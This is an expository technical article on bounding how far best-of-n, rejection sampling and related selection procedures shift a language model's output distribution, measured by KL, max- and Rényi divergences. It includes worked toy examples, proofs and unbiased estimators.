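# Bounding how far selection moves outputs from a base distribution by analysing the selection procedure

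## Divergence from a base distribution, and why it is hard to compute after selection

A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and software samples from that distribution, so the same prompt can yield a different answer each time. Developers take advantage of this by drawing several answers and returning only one. They may keep the answer that scores highest with a reward model (a second network that predicts which outputs people prefer), or the first program that passes a set of tests. This selection requires more sampling but no retraining. It also changes the distribution of returned answers, so an answer that the model alone would give once in a thousand tries can become common if the scoring favours it.

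Divergences are information theory's standard measures of how far one distribution is from another. Here, the base distribution, P, is the distribution of a single output drawn from the model without selection. The selected distribution, Q, is the distribution of the output that the whole selection procedure returns.

### Three outputs, two draws

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model with three possible outputs, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A procedure that draws twice from this model and keeps the better draw returns the worst output only if both draws are the worst one, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09. It returns the best output if at least one draw is the best one, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It returns the middle output with the remaining probability, 0.72.

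The density ratio, Q(y)/P(y), is the number of times likelier an output y is under Q than under P.

| Output | P | Q | Density ratio | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | −1.204 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| Best | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.642 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the last column over outputs drawn from Q:

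KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y)/P(y)] = 0.09(−1.204) + 0.72(0.182) + 0.19(0.642) ≈ 0.145.

The logarithms are natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so this divergence is about 0.21 bits. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and averaging over P instead, with the ratio inverted, gives 0.188 nats. Q comes first here because users receive outputs from Q.

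The max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio over all outputs. In the example it is log 1.9, or 0.642 nats. It is never smaller than the KL divergence, which is an average of the log density ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) treats both as Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a parameter called the order. Order 1 gives the KL divergence, order infinity gives the max-divergence, and the value never falls as the order rises. The KL divergence and the max-divergence are equal when every output that Q can return has the same density ratio. This happens when a procedure resamples until an output passes a test, in which case both equal log(1/p), where p is the chance that a single draw passes.

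In other cases, the max-divergence and the KL divergence can differ greatly. Suppose an output has probability one in a million under P, and selection raises it to one in a thousand while keeping the relative probabilities of all other outputs the same. The max-divergence is log 1000, about 6.9 nats. The KL divergence is about 0.006 nats, because Q returns that output only one time in a thousand.

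### What a small divergence rules out

These numbers matter because scores are imperfect. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, describes experiments by Gao and colleagues that distinguished a "golden" reward, representing what people really prefer, from a proxy reward that only predicts it. As optimisation against the proxy moved the outputs further from the base model, the golden reward fell. Both papers connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

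Divergence limits how much selection can increase a score's average error, where error is the amount by which the score overrates an output, on a scale from 0 to 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the average error under Q exceeds the average error under P by at most √(KL/2). For the toy procedure this limit is 0.27, fairly close to the 0.21 that the actual numbers allow in the worst case. The limit soon stops being useful as divergence grows, because at 2 nats it reaches 1, the largest difference possible on this scale.

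Beirami and colleagues suggest that a bound on divergence could assure a company's risk managers that the system it serves stays close to a reference model they consider safe. Proposals for AI that optimises only within verified limits need a similar bound. Engineers can test a base model at length, and a proven bound then limits how much selection can change the behaviour they tested. How much it limits rare failures is harder to determine and depends on which divergence is bounded.

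### Why Q is usually out of reach

In the toy model, Q took three short calculations. For a procedure that draws n candidates and returns one of them, the general expression is

Q(y) = Σ P(y₁) ⋯ P(yₙ) × Pr(the procedure returns y from the pool y₁, …, yₙ),

where the sum runs over every pool of candidates that could have come up. The returned output carries no record of the candidates it beat, so its probability has to account for all the sets of losers it might have beaten. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, write the probability as an average over pools in just this way for soft best-of-n, a procedure that picks one of n candidates at random and favours high scores without insisting on the highest.

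Dividing the expression by P(y) gives the density ratio. For any procedure that ignores the order of its candidates, this ratio is n times the average probability that y is selected over n − 1 other candidates drawn independently from P. In the toy model, n = 2, and the best output beats the other candidate with probability 0.9 and ties with probability 0.1. Counting a tie as half a win, it is selected with probability 0.95, so the ratio is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, as shown in the table.

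This calculation is easy with one rival and three outputs, but a hundred-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) has around 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms, and a pool of 16 such answers has around 10⁷⁵⁰⁰. Beirami and colleagues show that the sum over pools simplifies to Q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ when the procedure keeps the highest scorer and no two outputs tie. Here F(y) is the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. But F is a sum over an enormous set of outputs, and computing the KL divergence requires F for every y. Beirami and colleagues call estimating the divergence intractable when a model has many possible outputs.

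The divergence is harder to compute for procedures with more internal steps. *Measuring the non-asymptotic convergence of sequential Monte Carlo samplers using probabilistic programming* (2016) explains that when a sampler makes hidden random choices, the probability of an output is a sum over all the hidden choices that could have led to it, and this sum has exponentially many terms. A search that extends, discards and regrows partial answers has the same problem.

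Researchers who want exact figures therefore use small problems. Phan and colleagues compute Q exactly for a model with eight possible outputs. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, use a vocabulary of four tokens and outputs of three to ten tokens, which gives at most about a million sequences. For trained language models, they look no more than four tokens ahead and allow eight tokens at each step. For full responses, they use a bound instead of an exact figure.

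The scorer also makes the divergence hard to compute. How often an output wins depends on how it would rank against outputs that were never drawn. A reward model scores only the texts submitted to it and can't report what fraction of all possible texts would score lower. The same is true of a panel of human raters or a test suite on someone else's server.

The model's interface may also hide P itself. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models returned token probabilities at version 2.5 Pro but stopped from 3.0 Pro onwards, and that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. Providers that do return them usually give at most 20 tokens per position, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). *LLMbench* (2026) reports that the routing service OpenRouter passes on probabilities for OpenAI's models but not for most of the open-weight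 models it serves. Running an open-weight model on one's own machines gives access to P, but it does not make the sum over losing candidates any easier to compute.

Phan and colleagues give a method for estimating the divergence by sampling. They take an output that the procedure returned, enter it against many fresh sets of rivals, and average its chance of winning. One of their experiments used 2,000 sets of rivals for each of 50,000 outputs, or 100 million sets in total, which takes little compute on a grid of 1,000 points but a great deal with a large language model. With finitely many sets of rivals, the estimate is on average at or below the true divergence, whereas a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Sampling will also miss the largest density ratio if it belongs to an output too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

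### Counting what the procedure can do

A structural bound avoids these difficulties because it follows from how a procedure selects and uses no output probabilities. The density ratio above is n times a probability, so it is at most n, and the max-divergence is at most log n for any model and scorer. Such a bound can be loose. For the toy procedure it is log 2, or 0.693 nats, which is close to the max-divergence of 0.642 but nearly five times the KL divergence of 0.145.

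Longer procedures need some way to carry bounds from one stage to another, and two facts from information theory do most of that work.

The data processing inequality states that processing two distributions alike cannot drive them apart. If K is any operation on outputs, random or not, and K(Q) and K(P) are the distributions that result from applying it to draws from Q and P, then

D(K(Q)‖K(P)) ≤ D(Q‖P).

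Van Erven and Harremoës state the data processing inequality for Rényi divergences of every order, so D can be the KL divergence or the max-divergence. For example, suppose K maps the best output to "yes" and every other output to "no", and the probability of "yes" is 0.19 under Q and 0.1 under P. The KL divergence drops from 0.145 to 0.037 nats, but the max-divergence stays at 0.642 nats because K still separates the output with the largest ratio of Q to P from the others.

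The chain rule deals with outputs that arrive in steps, such as tokens or paragraphs. The KL divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of its expected step-by-step divergences:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E[ KL( Q(· | earlier steps) ‖ P(· | earlier steps) ) ],

where the expectation is over earlier steps drawn from Q. Let an output consist of two independent draws from the toy model. The procedure selects the better of two candidates at the first step, and does so again at the second step only if the first step came out best. The total is 0.145 + 0.19 × 0.145 ≈ 0.172 nats. The weight on the second term is 0.19 and not 0.1, since selection at the first step has already made the second selection more frequent.

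For Rényi divergences, which include max-divergence, *Shifted Composition III* (2024) notes that a supremum replaces the expectation, so each later step counts at its worst case, however unlikely that case is. In the two-step example, the output "best, best" has a density ratio of 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61, so the max-divergence is 1.284 nats. This is double the one-step figure, whereas the KL divergence rose by less than a fifth.

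Together the two tools can bound a divergence that nobody can compute. Draw a pool of n candidates from P, and let the procedure return candidate i with probability λᵢ, which depends on the scores in the pool. Now imagine a second chooser who ignores the scores and returns each candidate with probability 1/n. The output of this second chooser simply has distribution P. Compare complete records of the two, meaning the pool together with the choice. Both draw their pools in the same way, so by the chain rule the only divergence comes from the choice, and its expected value is E[Σ λᵢ log(nλᵢ)]. Then discard everything in the record except the returned output. By the data processing inequality the divergence cannot have grown, so

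KL(Q‖P) ≤ E[Σ λᵢ log(nλᵢ)].

Phan and colleagues prove this inequality for soft best-of-n. The right-hand side depends only on the selection weights, which the procedure already computes, so the bound doesn't require Q(y). In the toy example, the two draws are identical with probability 0.46, in which case the choice between them contributes nothing. When they differ, it contributes log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The bound is therefore 0.54 × 0.693 ≈ 0.374 nats, which is well below log 2 but more than twice the true value of 0.145. The excess is the information about the selection that is in the full record but not in the returned output.

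### Candidates as fresh draws from P

Most structural bounds assume that the candidates are independent draws from P. Beirami and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of best-of-n. It fails if the model generates its second attempt with the first in its context, because the second attempt then comes from a different distribution, which may favour outputs that P almost never produces.

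The premise also requires P to be the distribution that the software actually samples from. Kurennoy and colleagues give a small example in which a decoder combines two language models token by token. The combination they want would take a certain branch with probability 1/2, but the decoder takes it with probability 5/8. A structural bound for choosing among this decoder's outputs limits the distance from the decoder's distribution, but not the distance from the combination they wanted.

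Kurennoy and colleagues point out that no selection rule can return a response that was never proposed. When the candidates come from P, a procedure can therefore return only what P can produce, which keeps the density ratio finite. If an editing step after the selection can produce a text that has probability zero under P, both the KL divergence and the max-divergence become infinite.

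## Sampling until an output passes a test

Some tests have only two results, such as whether a program compiles or whether a text contains a banned word. The simplest way to use such a test is rejection sampling, which means drawing outputs from the model until one passes and returning that one. The test can also be a threshold on a score, in which case Beirami and colleagues call the procedure rewind-and-repeat. The divergence of the returned output's distribution from the base distribution P has an exact formula that depends only on p, the probability that a single draw from P passes.

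### The distribution of what comes out

Take an output y that passes the test. The procedure returns y on attempt k if the first k − 1 draws all fail, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and the next draw is y, which has probability P(y). Adding up over all k gives a geometric series:

Q(y) = P(y) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = P(y)/p.

Q is P restricted to the passing outputs, with each probability divided by p so that they add up to one. Every output the procedure can return has the same density ratio, 1/p, so both the KL divergence and the max-divergence are exactly log(1/p).

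In the toy model with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a test that only the worst output fails has p = 0.7. Q then gives the middle output probability 0.857 and the best one 0.143, and its divergence from P is log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.357 nats. If the test instead admits the top 1% of draws by score, as a quantilizer does, the divergence is log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats. Van Erven and Harremoës also prove a converse: if the Rényi divergence is finite and has the same value at every order, then Q must be P conditioned on some event. Conditioning on an event is the only kind of selection that makes the KL divergence and the max-divergence equal.

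The filter also doesn't change the relative probabilities of the outputs that pass. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If both sentences pass the test, the first is still 100 times more likely after filtering.

In their experiments, Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, wrote texts of 30 tokens, and about one in 435 contained the string "amazing". Sampling until the string appears therefore gives a KL divergence from the base distribution of log 435 ≈ 6.07 nats. In a second task, a version of GPT-2 continued stories with a gloomy opening, and a story passed if a sentiment classifier scored its final sentence above 0.98 for positivity. One in 200 passed, which gives 5.30 nats.

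### Why no other always-passing distribution is closer

Let R be any distribution whose outputs always pass, however a developer produces it. Apply the data processing inequality to the operation that replaces each output with its test result. Under R the result is "pass" with probability 1, and under P it is "pass" with probability p. The KL divergence between these two distributions over results is 1 × log(1/p), so

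KL(R‖P) ≥ log(1/p).

The inequality holds for the max-divergence as well, by the same argument. Sampling until a pass attains the minimum in both cases.

Kim and colleagues obtain a sharper statement for the KL divergence. Since P(y) = pQ(y) for every passing output, the log of R(y)/P(y) is the log of R(y)/Q(y) plus log(1/p). Averaging over R gives

KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) + log(1/p).

The first term on the right is zero only if R = Q, so Q is the unique minimiser. For example, a program that always returns the middle output of the toy model also passes the 0.7 test every time. Its divergence is log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.511 nats, and the extra 0.154 nats over the minimum is its divergence from Q.

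Drawing 435 texts to get one that passes takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model to produce the required word more often and then filtered its outputs. Fine-tuning raised the pass rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, or about one draw in 2.4. The filtered outputs diverge from the fine-tuned model by only 0.88 nats. But every returned text still contains the word, so the divergence from the original model is at least 6.07 nats. Developers who tested the original model and want a bound relative to it have to count the fine-tuning as part of the change. Prompting the model to use the word also raised the pass rate, but it distorted the outputs more. The texts were less varied, and the word tended to come near the beginning.

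The minimum applies only to procedures that must always pass. A developer who just wants high scores can use a procedure that diverges less from P. Beirami and colleagues compare procedures by win rate, the chance that a selected output outscores a fresh draw from P, with ties counting as half. A score threshold with pass probability p gives a win rate of 1 − p/2, because the returned output beats every failing draw and half of the passing ones. At p = 0.1, the win rate is 0.95 and the divergence is 2.30 nats. If the model has many possible outputs, each unlikely, best-of-19 has almost the same win rate with a divergence of at most 2.00 nats. However, it needs 19 draws, while sampling until a pass needs ten on average.

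### Estimating the divergence by counting attempts

When software retries until an output passes, p is usually unknown, but the software can count its attempts, M. Although the average of M is 1/p, log M underestimates the divergence, log(1/p), on average, because the average of the logarithms is less than the logarithm of the average. At p = 1/2, the average of log M is 0.51, while the divergence is 0.69.

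Beirami and colleagues show that a harmonic number removes this error completely. Write H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H(0) = 0. Then

E[H(M − 1)] = log(1/p).

To see why, note that the term 1/k appears in H(M − 1) exactly when M is greater than k, meaning that the first k draws all failed. This has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expectation is therefore

(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …,

which is the Taylor series of −log p. Beirami and colleagues' proof uses an equivalent series, grouped by the value of M.

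With p = 1/2, half of all runs pass on the first attempt and give an estimate of 0. A quarter need two attempts and give 1, an eighth need three and give 1.5, and a sixteenth need four and give 1.833. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates contribute 0, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.1146, which sum to 0.552. The remaining terms bring the total to log 2 ≈ 0.693.

The estimate uses no output probabilities, so it works for a model behind an interface that hides them. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, use the same formula to fit models of human behaviour, where a "pass" is a simulated response that matches what a participant did. They credit the formula to de Groot (1959) and show that no unbiased estimate from the same count has a lower variance. A single run is still very noisy. The variance rises as p falls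 but never exceeds π²/6, so the standard deviation is at most 1.28 nats. Averaging 100 runs reduces it to 0.13 or less.

*Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) gives a better way to use the same number of draws. If sampling continues until r outputs have passed, and this takes T draws in total, then H(T − 1) − H(r − 1) is also an unbiased estimate of log(1/p), with variance below 1/(r − 1). For 100 passes, the standard deviation is at most about 0.10.

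### Tests that accept at random

Some tests can give different verdicts on the same output. A human rater may be inconsistent, and a language model acting as judge may sample its answer. Let a(y) be the probability that the test accepts y. The overall acceptance rate is A = Σ P(y)a(y), and the geometric series now gives Q(y) = P(y)a(y)/A. Taking logarithms and averaging over Q,

KL(Q‖P) = log(1/A) − E[−log a(y)].

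So log(1/A) is still an upper bound, but it is too high by the average of −log a(y) over returned outputs. This excess is zero only if the test accepts every output in Q with probability 1.

Suppose a test accepts the three toy outputs with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The acceptance rate is 0.03 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.43, and log(1/0.43) ≈ 0.844 nats. The average of −log a(y) under Q is 0.644, so the true KL divergence is 0.844 − 0.644 = 0.200 nats. The max-divergence is still 0.844 nats, because the test always accepts the best output.

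The bound can also be positive when selection has no effect. A test that ignores the output and accepts one draw in a hundred at random leaves Q equal to P, but log(1/A) is 4.61 nats. This happens because, as Bauer and Mnih (2018) point out in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, multiplying a(y) by a constant changes the acceptance rate but not the distribution of accepted outputs. If the largest value of a(y) is known, dividing a(y) by it removes this slack, and the corrected bound equals the max-divergence.

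Counting attempts doesn't reveal the difference, since H(M − 1) now estimates log(1/A). If a(y) is known for the returned output y, adding log a(y) to H(M − 1) makes the estimate unbiased for the KL divergence again.

### Stopping after N attempts

Real software can't retry for ever. A common compromise is to allow N attempts and return the last draw if none of them passes. The chance of at least one pass is

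s = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Given a pass, the output has the distribution of P among passing outputs. Otherwise, it has the distribution of P among failing ones. Every passing output therefore has density ratio s/p, every failing output has density ratio (1 − s)/(1 − p), and

KL(Q‖P) = s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)].

This is the KL divergence between two pass/fail distributions with pass probabilities s and p. The max-divergence is log(s/p). Bauer and Mnih show that the average number of draws is s/p, so the max-divergence is the logarithm of that average.

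For p = 0.01 and N = 100, the chance of a pass is 0.634. The two terms are 2.631 and −0.364, so the KL divergence is 2.27 nats, compared with 4.61 nats without a limit. The table shows other limits for the same test.

| Attempts allowed | Returned outputs that fail | Average attempts | KL divergence | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6 | 0.13 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4 | 2.27 | 4.15 |
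| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| No limit | 0% | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The divergence is lower only because the procedure sometimes returns outputs that fail the test. With 100 attempts, more than a third of the outputs fail, which may be unacceptable if the test is a safety check.

The same figures hold for best-of-100 when the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. That procedure also returns a passing output if any of 100 draws passes and a failing output otherwise, so its Q is identical. The two procedures differ only in the number of draws. Best-of-100 always makes 100, while the retrying program makes 63.4 on average because it stops at the first pass.

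A program can instead return nothing when its attempts run out. *Uniform Race*, a 2026 paper on approximate rejection sampling, uses the same geometric series, cut off after N terms, to prove that the distribution of an accepted output then does not depend on N. Among the answers users receive, the divergence is the full log(1/p), even if N is small. If the program shows a fixed refusal message in place of an answer, that message is also an output, and its density ratio can be very large if P almost never produces it.

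### The pass probability varies between prompts

All of these formulas apply to one prompt at a time, because the probability p that a draw passes the test depends on the prompt. Nearly every draw may pass when the prompt asks for a short poem, but only one in a thousand may pass when it asks for a long program. For each prompt, the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the base distribution is log(1/p).

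Pooling prompts understates the divergence. Suppose half of a service's prompts have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.001. The overall pass rate for single draws is about 0.25, which would suggest a divergence of 1.38 nats. The true divergences are 0.69 and 6.91 nats, which average 3.80. Averaging H(M − 1) over prompts estimates the 3.80 correctly, but it does not show how large the divergence is on the worst prompts.

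A certificate for a prompt needs a lower bound on p, since a smaller p means a larger divergence. Failures alone cannot provide one. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare this to losing 100 times in a row on a slot machine. The win rate is probably below 1%, but it could be 0.1%, 0.01% or zero, which are very far apart on a logarithmic scale.

A single pass is enough to give an upper bound on the divergence. If the first pass comes on attempt 100, the harmonic estimate is H(99) ≈ 5.18 nats. If p were below 0.00051, a pass within 100 attempts would have a probability under 5%, so with 95% confidence the divergence is at most log(1/0.00051) ≈ 7.58 nats. More passes bring the upper bound closer to the estimate. After 101 passes, Mendo's variance bound puts the estimate's standard deviation below 0.1 for any p, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality then places the true divergence no more than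 0.44 nats above the estimate, again with 95% confidence. At the pass rate of 0.0023 in the "amazing" experiment, 101 passes take about 44,000 draws for a single prompt.

Limiting the number of attempts makes the estimate unnecessary. With a limit of N attempts, the procedure has the same Q as best-of-N with a pass/fail score, so its max-divergence is at most log N for every prompt. For example, a program that stops after 100 attempts and returns its last draw has a bound of 4.61 nats, even on untested prompts. The drawback is that some of the outputs it returns may fail the test. Without a limit, no finite bound covers all prompts unless p has a known positive minimum.

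## Keeping the best of n draws

A reward model gives each output a numerical score, and best-of-n is the simplest way to use it. The procedure draws n outputs independently from the base distribution P and returns the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 article by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, reports that WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning.

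The earlier bound of log n applies to both the max-divergence and the KL divergence of this procedure. The KL divergence also has a tighter bound, log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound also depends only on n, and is almost one nat lower when n is large.

### Ranks instead of scores

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score never changes which candidate wins. The derivation therefore replaces each score with its rank, u, which is the probability that a fresh draw from P scores lower. Suppose for now that two draws never tie. The rank of a single draw is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, since a draw has a 30% chance of landing in the bottom 30%, and likewise for any other percentage.

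The winner's rank is below u only if all n candidates have ranks below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n uⁿ⁻¹. A single draw has density 1 at every rank, so n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio between the selected distribution Q and P. With n = 100, the ratio is close to 100 for the best outputs and below 1 for outputs at or below the 95th percentile. An output of median rank becomes about 6 × 10²⁷ times less likely.

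The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over winners:

KL(Q‖P) = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) E[log U],

where U is the winner's rank. To find E[log U], note that −log U exceeds t exactly when U is below e⁻ᵗ, which has probability e⁻ⁿᵗ. This makes −log U an exponential random variable with mean 1/n. So E[log U] = −1/n, and

KL(Q‖P) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence | Max-divergence |
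|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.386 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 2.773 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 4.605 |
| 1000 | 5.909 | 6.908 |

When n is large, each doubling adds about log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of divergence, so large divergences take many draws. OpenAI notes that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws.

The same article explains that log n is a natural first guess because best-of-n resembles sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a KL divergence of exactly log n. But the winner of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, the chance that no draw lands there. These winners have lower density ratios, which reduce the average log ratio by almost one nat.

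For the toy model with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the formula gives a bound of 0.193 nats for best-of-2, and the true value is 0.145 nats. This bound is much tighter than log 2, and also tighter than the 0.374 nats obtained earlier from the selection weights. It isn't exact because two draws from the toy model often tie.

### A proof by data processing

Mroueh proves the bound without assuming that there are no ties, by showing that the same mechanical process can produce P from one random number and Q from another.

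We can generate an ordinary draw from P using an exponential random variable E, which has density e⁻ˣ for positive x. The quantity 1 − e⁻ᴱ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a rank. We find the score at that rank, then choose an output at random from those with that score, in the proportions that P gives them.

Processing the largest of n independent exponentials in the same way gives a draw from Q. This is because a larger exponential never leads to a lower score, so the largest leads to the highest of the n scores. Mroueh credits this way of representing sorted samples to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, who published it in 1953.

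By the data processing inequality, Q and P can be no further apart than the two random numbers that produced them. The largest exponential has density n(1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹e⁻ˣ, which is n(1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹ times the density of a single one. Substituting u = 1 − e⁻ˣ gives the same integral as before, so

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

Mroueh's condition is that the same random map from scores to outputs works for both distributions. Breaking ties at random satisfies it. So does a noisy score, such as a rating from an inconsistent human, as long as each candidate gets its score independently of the others.

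The data processing inequality holds for many divergences, so the same argument bounds them too. The table compares Mroueh's formulas for best-of-2 with the true values for the toy model, and gives the bounds for best-of-100.

| Divergence | Bound | n = 2 | Toy model, n = 2 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.945 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 0.333 | 0.252 | 49.3 |
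| KL | log n − (n − 1)/n | 0.193 | 0.145 | 3.615 |
| Rényi, order 2 | log[n²/(2n − 1)] | 0.288 | 0.225 | 3.917 |
| Rényi, infinite order (max-divergence) | log n | 0.693 | 0.642 | 4.605 |

The last two rows are cases of a general formula for the Rényi divergence of order α:

1/(α − 1) × log[nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1)].

It tends to the KL formula as α approaches 1 and to log n as α grows.

Total variation is the largest change that selection can make to the probability of any event, so it also limits the rise in a score's average error discussed earlier. For best-of-19, the limit is 0.80. Pinsker's inequality gives about 1, which rules out almost nothing. The total variation limit stays below 1 for every n.

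Mroueh also bounds the KL divergence in the reverse direction, KL(P‖Q), by n − 1 − log n. At n = 100 this bound is 94.4 nats, compared with 3.6 in the usual direction. It is larger because KL(P‖Q) averages over the base model's ordinary outputs, most of which best-of-100 makes extremely rare.

### From an equation to an upper bound

For several years, researchers treated the formula as the exact divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe their best-of-n divergences as "computed analytically" from the formula, and cite 2020 work by Stiennon and colleagues on learning to summarise from human feedback. Beirami and colleagues, who list six papers that state the formula as an equality, show that the equality is false for language models and prove that the formula is an upper bound.

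They also say that Hilton and Gao's derivation left a necessary assumption implicit. But OpenAI's published article does state the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A model that writes texts of limited length has finitely many possible outputs, so its distribution consists entirely of point masses. The formula was right for continuous distributions, and the mistake was to apply it to language models without allowing for this difference.

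Later papers adopted the correction. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes the formula as an upper bound that earlier work had taken for an exact value. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, also use it as a bound and give a simple case in which it is exact. In that case, the output is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and larger numbers score higher. The best of n draws then has density n yⁿ⁻¹ at y, as in the derivation from ranks.

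Mroueh proves equality when scores are continuous and each score identifies one output. The second requirement is stronger than necessary if the score is a fixed function of the output. The density ratio then depends only on the output's rank, so two outputs with the same score have the same ratio, and equality needs only that independent draws never tie. Continuous scores alone are not enough when scoring is noisy. If the scores were pure noise, best-of-n would return an ordinary draw from P and the divergence would be zero for every n.

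Beirami and colleagues' proof shows where the discrepancy comes from. It arranges the outputs from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, with each output covering a stretch as long as its probability under P. In the toy model, the worst output covers ranks 0 to 0.3, the middle one 0.3 to 0.9, and the best one 0.9 to 1. The probability that best-of-n returns an output is the area under the curve n uⁿ⁻¹ over its stretch.

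The formula includes all the variation in this density, even variation within a stretch. But the winning rank's position within its stretch cannot be recovered from the returned output, so the formula exceeds the true KL divergence. Each output's contribution to this gap is its probability under Q times the KL divergence of the winner's rank within the stretch from a uniform distribution. The contributions are 0.017 nats for the worst toy output, 0.031 for the middle one and 0.0001 for the best, which add up to 0.048 nats.

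Different outputs with tied scores have the same effect, because random tie-breaking gives them all the same density ratio, so they behave like one long stretch. The earlier pass/fail score, which 1% of draws pass, is an extreme case. With that score, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 2.27 nats, while the formula gives 3.62, even if the model never writes the same text twice.

### Two equally likely outputs

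The gap can grow without limit. Beirami and colleagues show this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence is therefore

KL(Q‖P) = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ),

where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) is the entropy of an event with probability x.

| n | True KL divergence | Formula |
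|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 1000 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

With 16 draws, the procedure almost always returns the better output, so further draws can't change much. The divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula keeps growing because it depends only on n. The max-divergence also stays below log 2 in this example, since an output with probability 1/2 can at most double in probability.

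Similarly, if a model has a finite number of outputs and the highest-scoring one has probability ε under P, best-of-n returns that output almost every time when n is large, and the KL divergence levels off at log(1/ε).

The divergence may level off more than once as n grows. In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the highest-scoring of five outputs has probability 10⁻⁴ and the other four share the rest equally. With 100 draws, the procedure usually returns the second-best output, and the divergence is about 1.41 nats, compared with 3.62 from the formula. The divergence stays near that level until n approaches 10,000, when the top output begins to appear regularly, and then climbs towards log 10,000 ≈ 9.21. The formula remains valid throughout, but a developer who measured the divergence at a few hundred draws and assumed it had stopped growing would greatly underestimate it for much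 larger n.

### How large the gap can be

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the true divergence from both sides. Their upper bound is

gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) Σ P(y)² ≤ 2n(n − 1)δ,

where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. The sum Σ P(y)² is the chance that two independent draws are identical. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the first bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs in the pool. If the pool almost never contains a repeat, and different outputs have different scores, the formula is almost exact.

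Suppose the most likely output has probability one in a million. With 16 draws, the gap is at most 0.0005 nats, which is negligible. With 1,000 draws, the bound rises to 2.0 nats, about a third of the formula's value.

Actual gaps can be much smaller than this. Beirami and colleagues test models with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 equally likely outputs. They find that the formula stays accurate until n approaches the number of outputs, after which the true divergence levels off. With 100 outputs and 10 draws, the bound on the gap is 1.8 nats, but an exact calculation gives 0.0004. With 100 draws, the gap is still only 0.04 nats, although the average pool contains about 50 identical pairs. With 1,000 draws, the gap reaches 1.30 nats, because the formula gives 5.91 and the true divergence is 4.60, almost exactly log 100.

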